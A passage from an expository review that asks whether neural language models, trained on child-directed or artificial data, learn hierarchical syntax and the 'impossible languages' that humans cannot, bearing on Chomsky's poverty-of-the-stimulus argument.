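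Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier made a better case for indirect evidence in 2011. They asked which kind of grammar best explains everything a child hears, and not just the questions. By Bayes' rule,

P(grammar | speech) ∝ P(speech | grammar) × P(grammar)

The first factor on the right measures how well the grammar fits the speech. The second, the prior, is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. A list of every sentence fits very well but has a low prior because it is so long. A grammar that lets any word follow any other is short, but it fits badly because it assigns most of its probability to nonsense. A hierarchical grammar can use one set of rules for noun phrases wherever they occur, while a grammar that adds one word at a time may need separate rules for subjects and objects. Perfors and colleagues found that, given enough speech to children, a hierarchical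 grammar offered the best balance between fit and simplicity.

This shows that the speech contains evidence for hierarchy, but not that an unbiased learner would find it. Warstadt and Bowman point out that the program chose among grammars the researchers had written and received words already sorted into syntactic categories.

Robert Berwick, Paul Pietroski, Beracah Yankama and Chomsky replied to these proposals in 2011. They argued that a child has to learn how questions relate to statements and to meanings, not merely which strings are grammatical. *Can eagles that fly eat?* asks whether the eagles can eat, and can't be used to ask whether they can fly. A model could give this string a high probability without capturing that fact. A child could also learn that English has a hierarchical grammar and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary, since a grammar can have phrases without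 every rule referring to them.

### Training networks on ambiguous data

Neural networks allow a more direct test. Researchers can train a network from random weights, using only examples that fit both rules, and then test it on sentences where the rules give different results. The rule its outputs follow reveals its inductive bias. The usual task also partly meets Berwick and colleagues' demand, because the network must turn a statement into a question.

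The standard data come from a small artificial grammar. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used a vocabulary of 75 words. Each example has a statement and a marker that tells the network either to copy it or to make it a question. The statements differ in whether they have a relative clause, such as *who doesn't sing*, and in which noun it describes:

| Relative clause | Example | Copied in training? | Made into a question in training? |
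|---|---|---|---|
| None | My walrus does move. | Yes | Yes |
| On the object | My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Yes | Yes |
| On the subject | My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Yes | No |

In the test, the network has to make questions from statements of the last kind. The structural rule gives *Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?* and the linear rule gives *Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?* The first word is enough to tell the two questions apart, so most researchers score only that word. Researchers still use related tasks with large language models. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), for example, includes question formation, the passive and changes of tense.

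McCoy, Frank and Linzen first tried this with recurrent networks in 2018. According to Warstadt and Bowman, five of the six designs preferred the linear rule. For the 2020 paper, they trained 100 copies of each design and added a second task, changing sentences from the past tense to the present. In *My zebra by the yaks swam*, the verb should become *swims* to agree with *zebra*, but a network that relies on the nearest noun will write *swim*.

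The typical LSTM got between 1 and 5 per cent of the questions right, depending on its type of attention. Another recurrent design got 78 per cent of the questions right but almost none of the tense items, so it probably had no general preference for hierarchy. Only a design whose computations followed the correct syntactic tree of each sentence succeeded on both, scoring 99 per cent on questions and 94 per cent on tense. When McCoy and colleagues gave it trees of the wrong shape, its scores fell to 5 and 7 per cent. An ordinary recurrent network given the correct trees as brackets in the text didn't develop a general preference for hierarchy.

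McCoy and colleagues also tested whether evidence about one construction would help with another. Training a network on tense examples that clearly required the structural rule raised its score on questions only from 1 to 9 per cent, so indirect evidence helped little, at least in these networks. They concluded that a human-like preference may require syntactic structure in the learner's design. They added that children might work out syntactic trees from intonation or meaning, so this requirement would not mean that children are born with them.

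Transformers did worse at first. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, report a median score of 0.03 per cent on the deciding questions, although all their networks got at least 95 per cent of questions of familiar types completely right. The transformers also failed a negation task. To negate *Because the cat will swim the bird will sing*, one should put *not* before *sing*, but the networks nearly always put it in the first clause.

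### Training for longer

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used the same question data and got nearly the opposite result. Earlier researchers had stopped training once a network did well on familiar types of sentence. Murty and colleagues continued for 300,000 steps, and the average score of their best design on the deciding questions rose from below 40 per cent to nearly 90. They called this "grokking", an existing term for when a network starts to generalize long after it has mastered its training data.

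Depth also mattered, with networks of intermediate depth learning the structural rule most often among those with 2 to 10 layers. Murty and colleagues also measured how closely each network's internal computations resembled those of a tree-shaped network. The best designs were the most tree-like, but even in networks that failed the test, the trees that best matched the computations were close to the correct syntax. So a network can build roughly the right phrases and still form questions by the wrong rule.

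### Networks that have already read English

All these networks started with no knowledge of English. Warstadt and Bowman took BERT, which had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, and trained it to sort sentences into two classes. These training examples fitted both a linear and a structural rule. In the task on questions, BERT had to tell grammatical questions from ungrammatical ones. All 20 runs classified both sentences correctly in more than 99 per cent of the test pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

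Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, gave pretrained networks the harder job of writing the question. They also tested the passive. The object of *The zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans* is the third noun, so a network that has learned to move the second noun to the front will wrongly choose *yak*. The table gives the percentage of deciding examples in which each network moved the right word:

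| Network | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, not pretrained | 11 | 33 | 5 | 44 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| T5 | 87 | – | 100 | – |
| BART | 96 | – | 100 | – |
| mT5 (multilingual) | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| mBART (multilingual) | 59 | 82 | 80 | 98 |

The four pretrained networks are all transformers trained to restore damaged text. They were given no syntax trees, so they somehow learned to prefer the structural rule from text alone.

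The new examples fitted both rules, but the billions of words the network had read before them may not have. If those words included questions with a relative clause on the subject, the network could have remembered the English rule. Warstadt and Bowman therefore included a task in which BERT had to sort sentences by a rule that isn't part of English grammar. *The critic who sang arias praised a lady* belonged to one class and *The critic who sings arias praised a lady* to the other, so the deciding feature could be the tense of the first verb or the tense of the verb in the relative clause. BERT was then tested on sentences like *The critic praised a lady who sang arias*, where the verb in the relative clause comes second. It used the structural feature, the tense of the verb in the relative clause, with a median score above 99 per cent. This result is better evidence than the results on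 questions that BERT had acquired a preference for hierarchy and not just a stock of English rules.

BERT didn't show this preference on every kind of sentence. It also passed a test with words like *himself*, though less consistently, but its median score was close to zero on sentences with the polarity item *any*. These included a type that people in a hurry also misjudge, such as *Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs*.

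### Training on speech to children

Yedetore and colleagues came closest to the original argument by training networks on what children hear. They used 9.6 million words of North American English from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children, after removing the children's own speech. They trained LSTMs and transformers on about 8.5 million of these words to predict the next word. Both predicted new text from the collection better than a 5-gram model and did well on many ordinary minimal pairs.

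They then gave the networks six versions of each deciding question. For *The dog who has seen a boy did try*, each version started with *has* or *did* and omitted the first auxiliary, the main auxiliary or neither from its original place. The networks most often chose the type *Has the dog who has seen a boy try?* They chose the correct type, *Did the dog who has seen a boy try?*, second least often. Two of the six versions fit a purely structural rule, the correct one and the one that repeats *did*, an error children sometimes make. LSTMs chose one of these two 26 per cent of the time and transformers 27 per cent, less than the 33 per cent expected from random choice.

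A second experiment trained networks on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions from real speech to children. The networks almost always started new questions of familiar types with the right word. When the two rules disagreed, they followed the linear rule more often than the structural one. Sometimes they followed neither, and their output depended on which auxiliaries were in the sentence. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually put the same one at the front wherever it had been in the statement. First training the networks to predict the next word across the whole collection did not reliably help.

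Yedetore and colleagues take this as support for a built-in preference for hierarchy. They reason that if the words children hear contained clear evidence for the structural rule, the best general-purpose learners available should have found it. They concede that another such learner might succeed where these two failed. Murty's results are a reason to take that possibility seriously, because small changes in depth or training time can reverse the outcome.

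### Predicting every word

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, explain much of the disagreement between the earlier experiments. They trained transformers from scratch on the same kind of artificial data with five different objectives. The clearest contrast is between language modelling, where the network has to predict every word of the statement and then every word of the question, and sequence-to-sequence training, where it reads the statement and has to predict only the output. Murty and colleagues had used language modelling, while Petty and Frank, like McCoy and colleagues, had used sequence-to-sequence training.

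Only language modelling led to consistently good results on all five of their tasks, which included English and German questions, passives, tense and agreement. Even so, it averaged about 75 per cent on English questions over five runs, with some runs reaching 100. All the objectives got the same amount of training on this task, so longer training can't fully explain Murty's success. A recurrent network also learned the structural question rule with language modelling but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective, which suggests that the objective contributed a lot to McCoy and colleagues' failures.

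A likely reason is that the statements contain evidence about structure that a network doesn't need if it only has to copy them. In *My walrus that the dogs do follow does move*, a language model has to predict *does* after *follow*, and this *does* agrees with *walrus*, not with the nearer *dogs*. A sequence-to-sequence network receives the whole sentence as input and can copy *does* without using the agreement. McCoy and colleagues had noted that agreement of this kind was a clue to hierarchy in their data, but their networks had little need to use it.

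Ahuja and colleagues explain the preference with the Bayesian method of Perfors and colleagues. A language model has to account for whole sentences, and one hierarchical grammar may be simpler than a collection of linear rules for all the connections between words, even though a single linear rule such as "move the first auxiliary" is short. To check this, they wrote four grammars for an agreement task and scored each on 120 types of sentence, then on a smaller set of 12. The scores are logarithms, so the one closest to zero is best, and the prior and the fit add up to the total.

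| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Word by word, with linear agreement | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of all the types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Anything can follow anything | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

The hierarchical grammar scores best by a wide margin on the larger set because it is much simpler than the word-by-word grammar and fits almost as well. On the smaller set, the crudest grammar scores best. The transformers' results followed the same pattern. Those trained on 120 types chose the structurally correct verb nearly 100 per cent of the time, and those trained on 12 types did so about half the time, which is consistent with no preference.

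The match is encouraging, but the two data sets behind it differ in more than their scores, since only the larger one has relative clauses. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested the effect of such clauses by training language models from 50 random starting points on the usual ambiguous questions and changing only the statements that the models had to copy. All 50 models failed to learn the structural question rule when no copied statement had a relative clause in the middle of the main clause, as in *My unicorn who doesn't sing does move*, but the models strongly favoured the rule when every copied statement had one.

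Trained on the same mixture, some models settled on the structural rule and scored 100 per cent on the deciding questions, others settled on the linear rule and scored zero, and the rest kept switching during training. Ahuja and colleagues found signs that the two rules compete inside a single network. When the network scored 30 per cent on the deciding questions, switching off some of its attention operations raised the score to 100, and switching off others lowered it to zero. After they added 10,000 deciding examples to the 100,000 ambiguous ones, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the linear rule.

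So indirect evidence can work, contrary to what the first experiments suggested. The copied statements determine which question rule a network learns, even though they don't show how to form a question. Futrell and Mahowald cite the contrast between McCoy's early result and Ahuja's as a case where a more realistic objective produced the right generalization. That is fair for the artificial data, but Yedetore and colleagues' networks also learned by predicting every word, and they still preferred the wrong questions when trained on real speech to children. Part of the reason may be that such speech contains few of the useful statements. Sentences in the CHILDES collection average 5 words, compared with 25 in Wikipedia, and a 5-word sentence has little room for a relative clause in the middle.

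### How much language a learner needs

By the age of three, American children have heard roughly 10 to 33 million words, according to an estimate that Yedetore and colleagues take from Betty Hart and Todd Risley. At the same rate, a five-year-old has heard about 17 to 55 million. Yedetore's networks were trained on slightly fewer words than the low end of the estimate for a three-year-old, so they may have needed more. The pretrained networks had far more than any child. Some fairly small versions of T5 learned from about 34 billion words, at least a thousand times as many as a three-year-old has heard. Meta's Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens.

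The kind of text also matters. *How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) found that pretraining on simple language, such as speech to children, produced a preference for hierarchy with about a tenth as much data as web text or Wikipedia required. Its collection of speech to children had only 5 million words. This does not contradict Yedetore's result, because the two experiments tested different things. After pretraining, Mueller and Linzen trained their networks on 100,000 artificial examples, about half of which were statements to copy, including some with a relative clause on the subject. Yedetore's networks were trained only on real speech and real questions. Speech to children may therefore prepare a network to learn the structural rule from helpful examples without being enough to teach the rule by itself.

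The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much models can learn from limited text. Its main tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words. On the organizers' tests, the best entries in the first year outscored some models trained on trillions of words, largely because of improvements to the network's design. Many teams trained on easy text before harder text, but this seldom helped much. The most successful approach in 2024 combined next-word prediction with filling in missing words. Entries that used more computation also tended to do better, partly by training on the same text many times. From 2025 the rules allowed only ten passes through the text, which is still more than a child gets, since a child hears each remark once. The 2026 competition added a multilingual track.

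These results show that a model can learn a good deal of grammar without trillions of words, but not that it can learn the question rule from as few words as a child does. At Hart and Risley's rates, a child takes between 9 and 30 years to hear 100 million words, and the children Crain and Nakayama tested were at most five. The competition's scores also combine many tests, most of which don't measure what a model does when its evidence fits two rules.

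The amount of data does not matter to the impossibility claim, because a single success refutes it. Murty's and Ahuja's networks started with random weights, were trained only on strings, and learned the structural question rule without any example that required it. The results from BERT also show that a preference for hierarchy can itself be learned from text. The impossibility claim can therefore no longer serve as a premise in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

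The argument for an innate preference can still use a weaker premise, that nobody has shown how to learn the rule from what a child hears. The amount and kind of data matter a great deal. Children may be using an innate preference to compensate for what their data lack, but they also have information that the networks lacked. They hear intonation, which often marks the edges of phrases, and they can see what people are talking about and get a response when they speak. But they have to find the words in a continuous stream of sound, while the networks received them already separated.

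If a network learned the question rule from 30 million words of ordinary speech to children, children would not need an innate preference for hierarchy to do the same, though they might still have one. If every network without such a preference kept failing, even when given sound, vision and conversation, that would be good evidence that children start with something the networks lack. Researchers would then have to find out whether it is specific to language.

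## Whether models learn languages that people cannot

A learner can also differ from children by learning too much. If children have an innate preference for hierarchical rules, some languages should be very hard or impossible for them to learn. A network that learned those languages as easily as English would be a poor theory of how children learn. Linguists use the term "impossible languages" for invented languages whose rules break a supposed universal of human language, for example by counting words. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) quotes Chomsky's 1991 remark that someone who knows about universal grammar, the inborn basis of language in his theory, can "readily design languages that will be unattainable by the language faculty".

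### The argument

In a *New York Times* essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Moro, Greco and Cappa (2023), in *Large languages, impossible languages and human brains*, similarly claimed that nothing is impossible for a language model in the way that some languages are impossible for people. The argument runs:

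1. People cannot acquire a language whose rules depend on counting words.
2. Language models acquire such a language as easily as a natural one.
3. A theory of the human capacity for language must explain why people can acquire some languages and not others.
4. So language models are not such a theory.

This is hard to reconcile with the impossibility claim. Natural languages have structure-dependent rules, so if models learn possible and impossible languages equally well, they must learn those rules. Chomsky and colleagues could reply that they put "learn" in quotation marks and glossed it as "memorize". But memorizing sentences would not have helped networks choose the right verb in nonsense sentences they had never seen.

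The argument matters more to the claim of innateness than to the claim that syntax depends on hierarchical structure. If networks with no built-in grammar were biased against counting rules, children's bias against them might not need a language-specific explanation either.

In 2023, little evidence supported the second premise. Manova's *A reply to Moro et alia's claim* complains that two short articles by Moro and co-authors never name a model that produces an impossible language. Chomsky and the other critics cited only one experiment, a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. They trained recurrent networks on unnatural versions of a language, including one with partly reversed sentences, and found that the networks still learned subject–verb agreement very accurately.

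### What people can learn

The first premise also needs evidence. In 1993, Neil Smith, Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli and a colleague published a study of Christopher, a man who could not live independently but had learned more than a dozen languages. They taught him Berber, a North African language he did not know, and Epun, an invented language with some impossible rules. One Epun rule marked emphasis by adding a suffix to the third word of the sentence, whatever that word was. Christopher learned Berber well but never worked out the suffix rule, and neither did the students in the comparison group.

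The students' failure is the more useful result because Christopher's mind was unusual in many ways. The result shows that people don't readily look for counting rules when they think they are learning a language, but it doesn't show that they can't learn such rules.

In *Broca's area and the language instinct* (2003), Mariacristina Musso, Moro and colleagues scanned German speakers' brains while teaching them rules. Some of the rules came from Italian or Japanese. Others used the same words but depended on word position. One negated a sentence by putting *no* after the third word, so *Paolo mangia la pera*, "Paolo eats the pear", became *Paolo mangia la no pera*. As people got better at the real rules, activity increased in part of Broca's area, a region associated with syntax. It did not increase in this way for the positional rules.

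Futrell and Mahowald point out that participants in this study learned the unnatural rules about as accurately as the real ones. The difference was in their brain activity. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' page *Artificial grammar learning* nevertheless cites the study as showing that people can learn a new language only if it follows the principles of natural grammars.

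A defender of the first premise can plausibly reply that the participants treated the positional rules as a puzzle and the real ones as language, but this changes the argument. If people can learn a counting rule and just use a different part of the brain for it, then a model's accuracy on such a rule doesn't distinguish it from a person. The second premise would have to be that models handle both kinds of rule the same way internally.

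The participants were also adults who already spoke German, while the innateness claim is about children. The commentary *A promise of LLMs* notes that children often make language more regular as they learn it, while adults tend not to. The decisive experiment would be to raise children on an impossible language, but that would be deeply unethical, as Kallini and Potts (2025) observe in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*. They add that the historical record is a poor substitute, since migration and contact between peoples also affect which languages exist.

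The safest version of the first premise is therefore that people have strong biases against such languages, which Chemla and Nefdt also describe. The corresponding question about models is how much harder such languages are for them to learn.

### English with its words rearranged

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by altering English text. They created each language by applying one rule to every sentence in the BabyLM collection, which has about 100 million words. The table shows what happens to *He cleans his very messy bookshelf*. The sentence has nine tokens because the tokenizer splits *bookshelf* into *books*, *he* and *lf* and counts the full stop as a token.

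| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | No change | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for all sentences with the same number of tokens | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | One fixed order within each block of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
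| Even–odd | Every second token, starting with the first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Partial reversal | Insert R at a random point and reverse what follows | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Full reversal | Insert R at a random point and reverse everything | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Token hop | Replace the verb's ending with a marker four tokens later | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
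| Word hop | Replace the verb's ending with a marker four words later | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

In the two hop languages, S marks a singular verb and P a plural one. These languages are the closest to the original argument because their rules require counting. Each group of languages also had a control that resembled English. The control for the reversals contained R but kept the normal word order, and the control for the hops put S or P directly after the verb.

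Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on each language from random weights, five times with different starting points. They measured learning by perplexity, which is a way of expressing average surprisal:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per token)

An average surprisal of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A model that learns a language quickly needs few training steps to reach a low perplexity.

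Perplexity has a useful property here. The probability of two tokens occurring together is the same whichever one we start from:

P(a) × P(b | a) = P(b) × P(a | b)

So a perfect model of both English and reversed English would assign the same total surprisal to a sentence and its reversal. The same is true of any rearrangement that can be undone, including the fixed shuffle and the hops. If one of these languages is harder for GPT-2 than its control, the reason must be some limit or bias of GPT-2 or its training.

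The random shuffle is different because it can't be undone. Nine different tokens can be arranged in 362,880 orders. If only one of these is good English, shuffling adds about 18 bits of surprisal to the sentence, and no learner could avoid this.

GPT-2 did worst on the random shuffle, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles, which were harder when the blocks were larger. Local shuffles in blocks of three and the even–odd language were closest to English, but English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The reversals were much closer to their control. The hop languages also had slightly higher perplexities than their control, but Kallini and colleagues describe the differences as "quite minimal".

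Average perplexity could hide a difficulty with counting, because most tokens in a hop sentence are unrelated to the marker. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured surprisal where the marker should appear. In the control language, S should follow *He clean*, so they compared the surprisal of S with that of *his*, the word that would come next if the marker were missing. They made the same comparison four tokens or four words later in the hop languages. GPT-2 learned to predict the marker in the right place in all three languages, but it did so best in the control. It did better when the distance was counted in tokens than in words, probably because its input is tokens and it has to infer where words end.

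Kallini and colleagues then swapped activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects, much as other researchers did to study fillers and gaps. In all three languages, information about number stayed at the subject's position until about the third layer and then moved to the position just before the marker. The control network learned to do this sooner.

This contrasts with Musso's brain scans, in which the real and unnatural rules produced different patterns of activity. It gives some support to the view that GPT-2, unlike people, processes a counting rule in the same way as a natural one. But the experiment traced only how the network carries grammatical number to the marker, not how it detects that four words have passed, which is the unnatural part of the task.

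The results refute "equal facility" for GPT-2. They are weaker evidence that GPT-2 shares the human preference for hierarchy. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's bias is towards information locality, the tendency for parts of a text that help predict each other to be close together. Shuffling a sentence separates words that belong together, such as *messy* and *bookshelf*, so a learner with this bias would have difficulty learning the result even if it did not represent phrases.

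### Counting or distance

Hunter (2025) argues in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones* that the most important comparison has a confound. In the control for the hop languages, the marker comes right after the verb. A learner can place it there without using constituents, because "zero words after the verb" is as much a counting rule as "four words after the verb", and the two rules differ only in distance.

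A fairer control would put the marker at the end of a phrase. Suppose the rule is "after the object of the verb", and compare it with word hop in *He cleans the shelf every single day*:

- Counting rule: *He clean the shelf every single S day.*
- Constituent rule: *He clean the shelf S every single day.*

In *He cleans his very messy bookshelf*, both rules put the marker at the end because the object is four words long. A researcher could choose sentences whose objects average four words, so that both rules put the marker equally far from the verb on average. If GPT-2 still learned the constituent rule faster, distance could not explain the result.

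The objection is right, and it applies to most of the other languages as well. A shuffle destroys phrases, but it also moves related words apart. Full reversal keeps the words of every phrase together. It turns *the shelf* into *shelf the*, but the words still form the same tree.

Reversed English may not be an impossible language. Kallini and colleagues say that its syntax looks plausible, but that reversal would disrupt how words like *he* refer back to earlier ones. Everaert and colleagues, however, hold that the rules for interpreting such words depend on c-command and ignore order, so reversing a sentence should not affect them. Anyone who thinks that syntax builds unordered sets has little reason to expect a learner to reject backwards English. Partial reversal is a better example of an impossible language, because the randomly placed marker can split a phrase so that only part of it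 is reversed.

### Whether one success is enough

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, think that researchers have drawn the wrong lesson from these experiments. In their view, if a model can learn a single language that people can't, it does not learn like a person, even if it has difficulty with other languages.

They support this with the "no free lunch" theorems, which say roughly that any learner, human or not, that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. GPT-2's trouble with the random shuffle is not evidence about human biases, since there is no order to learn. The fixed shuffle does have an order, but a different one for each sentence length. Bowers and Mitchell compare this to learning many random languages at once, which would be harder than learning one under any theory. GPT-2 learned several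 other impossible languages almost as easily as English, including the partial reversal, which is similar to one of Bowers and Mitchell's own from 2020.

They are right about the shuffles. Their logic also counts against the claim that GPT-2 is an adequate model of how people learn language. But Chomsky and colleagues made a universal claim too, and one clear difference between a possible language and an impossible one is enough to refute it. GPT-2's slower learning of word hop is such a difference, even though it is small and may be due to distance.

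The argument also requires the learned language to be impossible for people. Bowers and Mitchell count reversed languages among the models' successes, citing a study by Luo, Ramscar and Love that used reversed scientific text, but these are doubtful examples of impossible languages. Counting rules are better examples, but Musso's participants learned counting rules too. So the falsification is less decisive than the title of Bowers and Mitchell's commentary suggests, at least until someone shows what people do when they learn a whole language of this kind.

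### Nine languages

The result might also depend on the choice of English. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) repeated the experiment with English and eight other languages: Danish, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. The researchers altered each language in six ways, trained GPT-2 from random weights on about 90 million tokens of each version, and compared the perplexity curves.

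If GPT-2 were biased toward possible languages, the natural version should have had the lower average perplexity in most of the 54 comparisons. It did so in 28, just over half, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.892). In many cases, the two curves were nearly identical. The natural version had the lower average perplexity in eight of nine languages when the alteration was swapping neighbouring tokens, but in only two of nine when it was full reversal and two of nine when it was swapping the first and third tokens of each sentence.

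Ziv and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 separates natural languages as a group from impossible ones, and found that it does not. Perplexity differed much more between natural languages than between a language and its altered versions. Every version of Russian and Italian, for example, had higher perplexity than any version of the other seven languages. The check is sensible, but perplexity also depends on the text and on how a language divides meaning into words, so it would be surprising if every natural language had scored better than every altered one.

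The coin-toss result depends heavily on the choice of alterations. Full reversal leaves the hierarchy intact, and swapping the first and third tokens leaves most of the sentence unchanged. Without these two, the natural version wins 24 of the remaining 36 comparisons. Dropping these two after seeing the results would be unfair, but a total over all six alterations wrongly treats all six as equally good examples of impossible languages. Counting wins also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one.

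The disagreement with Kallini's results on English is harder to dismiss. Ziv and colleagues split text at spaces instead of into word pieces, used different training settings, and did not gradually raise the learning rate at the start of training. They admit that such choices could reverse the results, but argue that if ease of learning explains which languages exist, the explanation shouldn't depend on such details. This is a strong point, because if GPT-2's preference for English depends on the tokenizer, it is risky to attribute that preference to the design of transformers, let alone use it to explain human languages.

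In *Large language model probabilities cannot distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Evelina Leivada and colleagues tested four existing models rather than training new ones. They measured the surprisal that the models gave to ungrammatical sentences, and to grammatical ones that were odd in meaning or unsuitable in context. They reasoned that if probability marks the limits of grammar, the ungrammatical sentences should stand out. But the odd or unsuitable sentences consistently had higher surprisal.

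This fits Hu and colleagues' account, in which a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. The study does not show whether a model could learn a language in which the ungrammatical sentences were the norm.

### Larger models

GPT-2 small has about 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters on most of Kallini's languages. This table gives the percentage increase in perplexity over the matching control.

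| Language | GPT-2 | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3 | 39.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Even–odd | 30.3 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Full reversal | 1.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | – | – |
| Token hop | 8.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Word hop | 32.9 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

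The penalty for word hop falls from about 33 per cent in GPT-2 to 13 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, or from about 0.4 bits of surprisal per token to less than 0.2. The penalty for token hop almost disappears. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages, and that their results are closer to Chomsky's position than to Kallini's. Only the random shuffle gets relatively harder as models in the same family grow, which makes sense because a random order can't be predicted.

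Size may not be the cause, however. The Llama models had already been trained on about 9 trillion tokens, and the Qwen models on about 18 trillion. Jia and colleagues then fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on only about 10 million words of altered text. A model that has already learned English has to learn only what the alteration does. It is a little like Musso's German speakers, who met the counting rules as adults. Kallini's networks had to learn the words, the grammar and the counting rule all at once, which is closer to what a child would face.

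The table suggests that size is not the main factor. The smallest Qwen has half a billion parameters, fewer than either Llama, but its penalty for word hop is only 2.2 per cent. A Qwen 28 times as large does only one percentage point better. Qwen was trained on twice as much text before the experiment, but the text was different and so was the tokenizer. Percentages from the two families are therefore not strictly comparable, and we can't tell from the table which of these differences matters.

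The starting point of 33 per cent is also uncertain, since Kallini and colleagues used a network of the same size and found only minimal differences between the hop languages and their control. They trained it on about ten times as much text, so a shortage of data may explain some of the penalty in Jia's GPT-2. Isolating the effect of size would require training small and large models from random weights on the same amount of each language.

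Jia and colleagues explain their results by "semantic coherence", how easily a language's structure conveys meaning. They argue that larger models rely less on syntax and more on meaning, so these models can learn any language that preserves the meaning. But their scheme gives the fixed shuffle and the full reversal the same coherence, because both can be undone, while Llama 3B has a penalty of 37 per cent for the shuffle and none for the reversal. Information locality explains this difference better, since only the reversal keeps neighbouring words together.

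The study weakens any claim that language models in general resist counting rules as people do. A current model that has already learned English can learn a counting version of it with little difficulty. It remains unknown whether the same model could have learned the counting version first, as its only language.

### A test or a tool

The comparison depends too much on the choice of languages to work as a pass-or-fail test. A network can pass by learning randomly shuffled English poorly, as every learner does, or fail by learning reversed English, which might be a possible human language. Ziv and colleagues give the example of an English in which every sentence is said four times in a row. No such language exists, but nobody thinks its absence tells us much about the mind. A decisive test would need a language that people demonstrably can't acquire and that differs from a natural one only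 in whether its rules refer to structure.

Kallini and Potts propose using models to find out which biases make a learner prefer possible languages. Researchers would first collect clear examples of possible and impossible languages, then train models on closely matched pairs. They would look for the biases behind the results and state exactly how each might correspond to something in people. They would then change the model's design, data or training objective to see whether the model got better at separating possible languages from impossible ones, and repeat the process with the new model.

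For example, reducing a transformer's nearly perfect memory for earlier text might make it rely more on nearby words, and so make some impossible languages harder for it to learn. If it did, memory limits, which are not specific to language, could explain part of the human preference. In this programme a model's failures are as useful as its successes, and it doesn't matter much that GPT-2 is a poor model of a child. Futrell and Mahowald similarly reject what they call the "As Good As it Gets Assumption", that language-model research can never tell us more about linguistics than it had by 2026.

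Kallini and Potts also point out that models have no sharp boundary between learning a language and failing to learn it, and they suspect that people don't either. A gradual difference would fit the evidence from Musso's study better than the strict version of Chomsky's argument does. But it also makes the argument harder to test, because a claim that people find a language "harder" needs a measure that applies to both people and networks, and perplexity after 3,000 training steps has no obvious human equivalent.

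The programme could also become circular. If researchers keep adjusting a model until it rejects the languages that linguists consider impossible, its rejections will reflect the linguists' list. Kallini and Potts hope that models might eventually provide evidence about languages whose status is unclear, but that evidence would be convincing only if the models first judged clear cases correctly, using cases that nobody had used to adjust them. Hunter has described new pairs that bring constituent structure into the comparison, and researchers could keep some of these back for testing.

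## Does the success of language models refute generative theory?

Kallini and Potts want to use language models as tools for studying language. Piantadosi makes a bigger claim, that the models are themselves theories of language, and better ones than generative linguists have produced. His case contains two arguments. One is about what a learner needs:

1. Generative linguists held that nobody could learn a human language without certain built-in principles.
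2. Language models have learned nearly all the grammar that linguists care about.
3. Nobody built those principles into the models.
4. So a learner can do without them.

The other is about which theory linguists should use:

1. A trained language model is a theory of language.
2. It predicts which sentences people produce and accept better than any generative theory does.
3. Linguists should prefer the theory that predicts better.
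4. So they should prefer language models to generative theories.

The built-in principles he has in mind include binary branching, the restrictions on islands, and the binding principles, which govern what words like *himself* can refer to.

The argument about learning could succeed even if the argument about theories failed. In the same way, a glider is not a theory of birds, but it disproves the claim that nothing can fly without flapping its wings.

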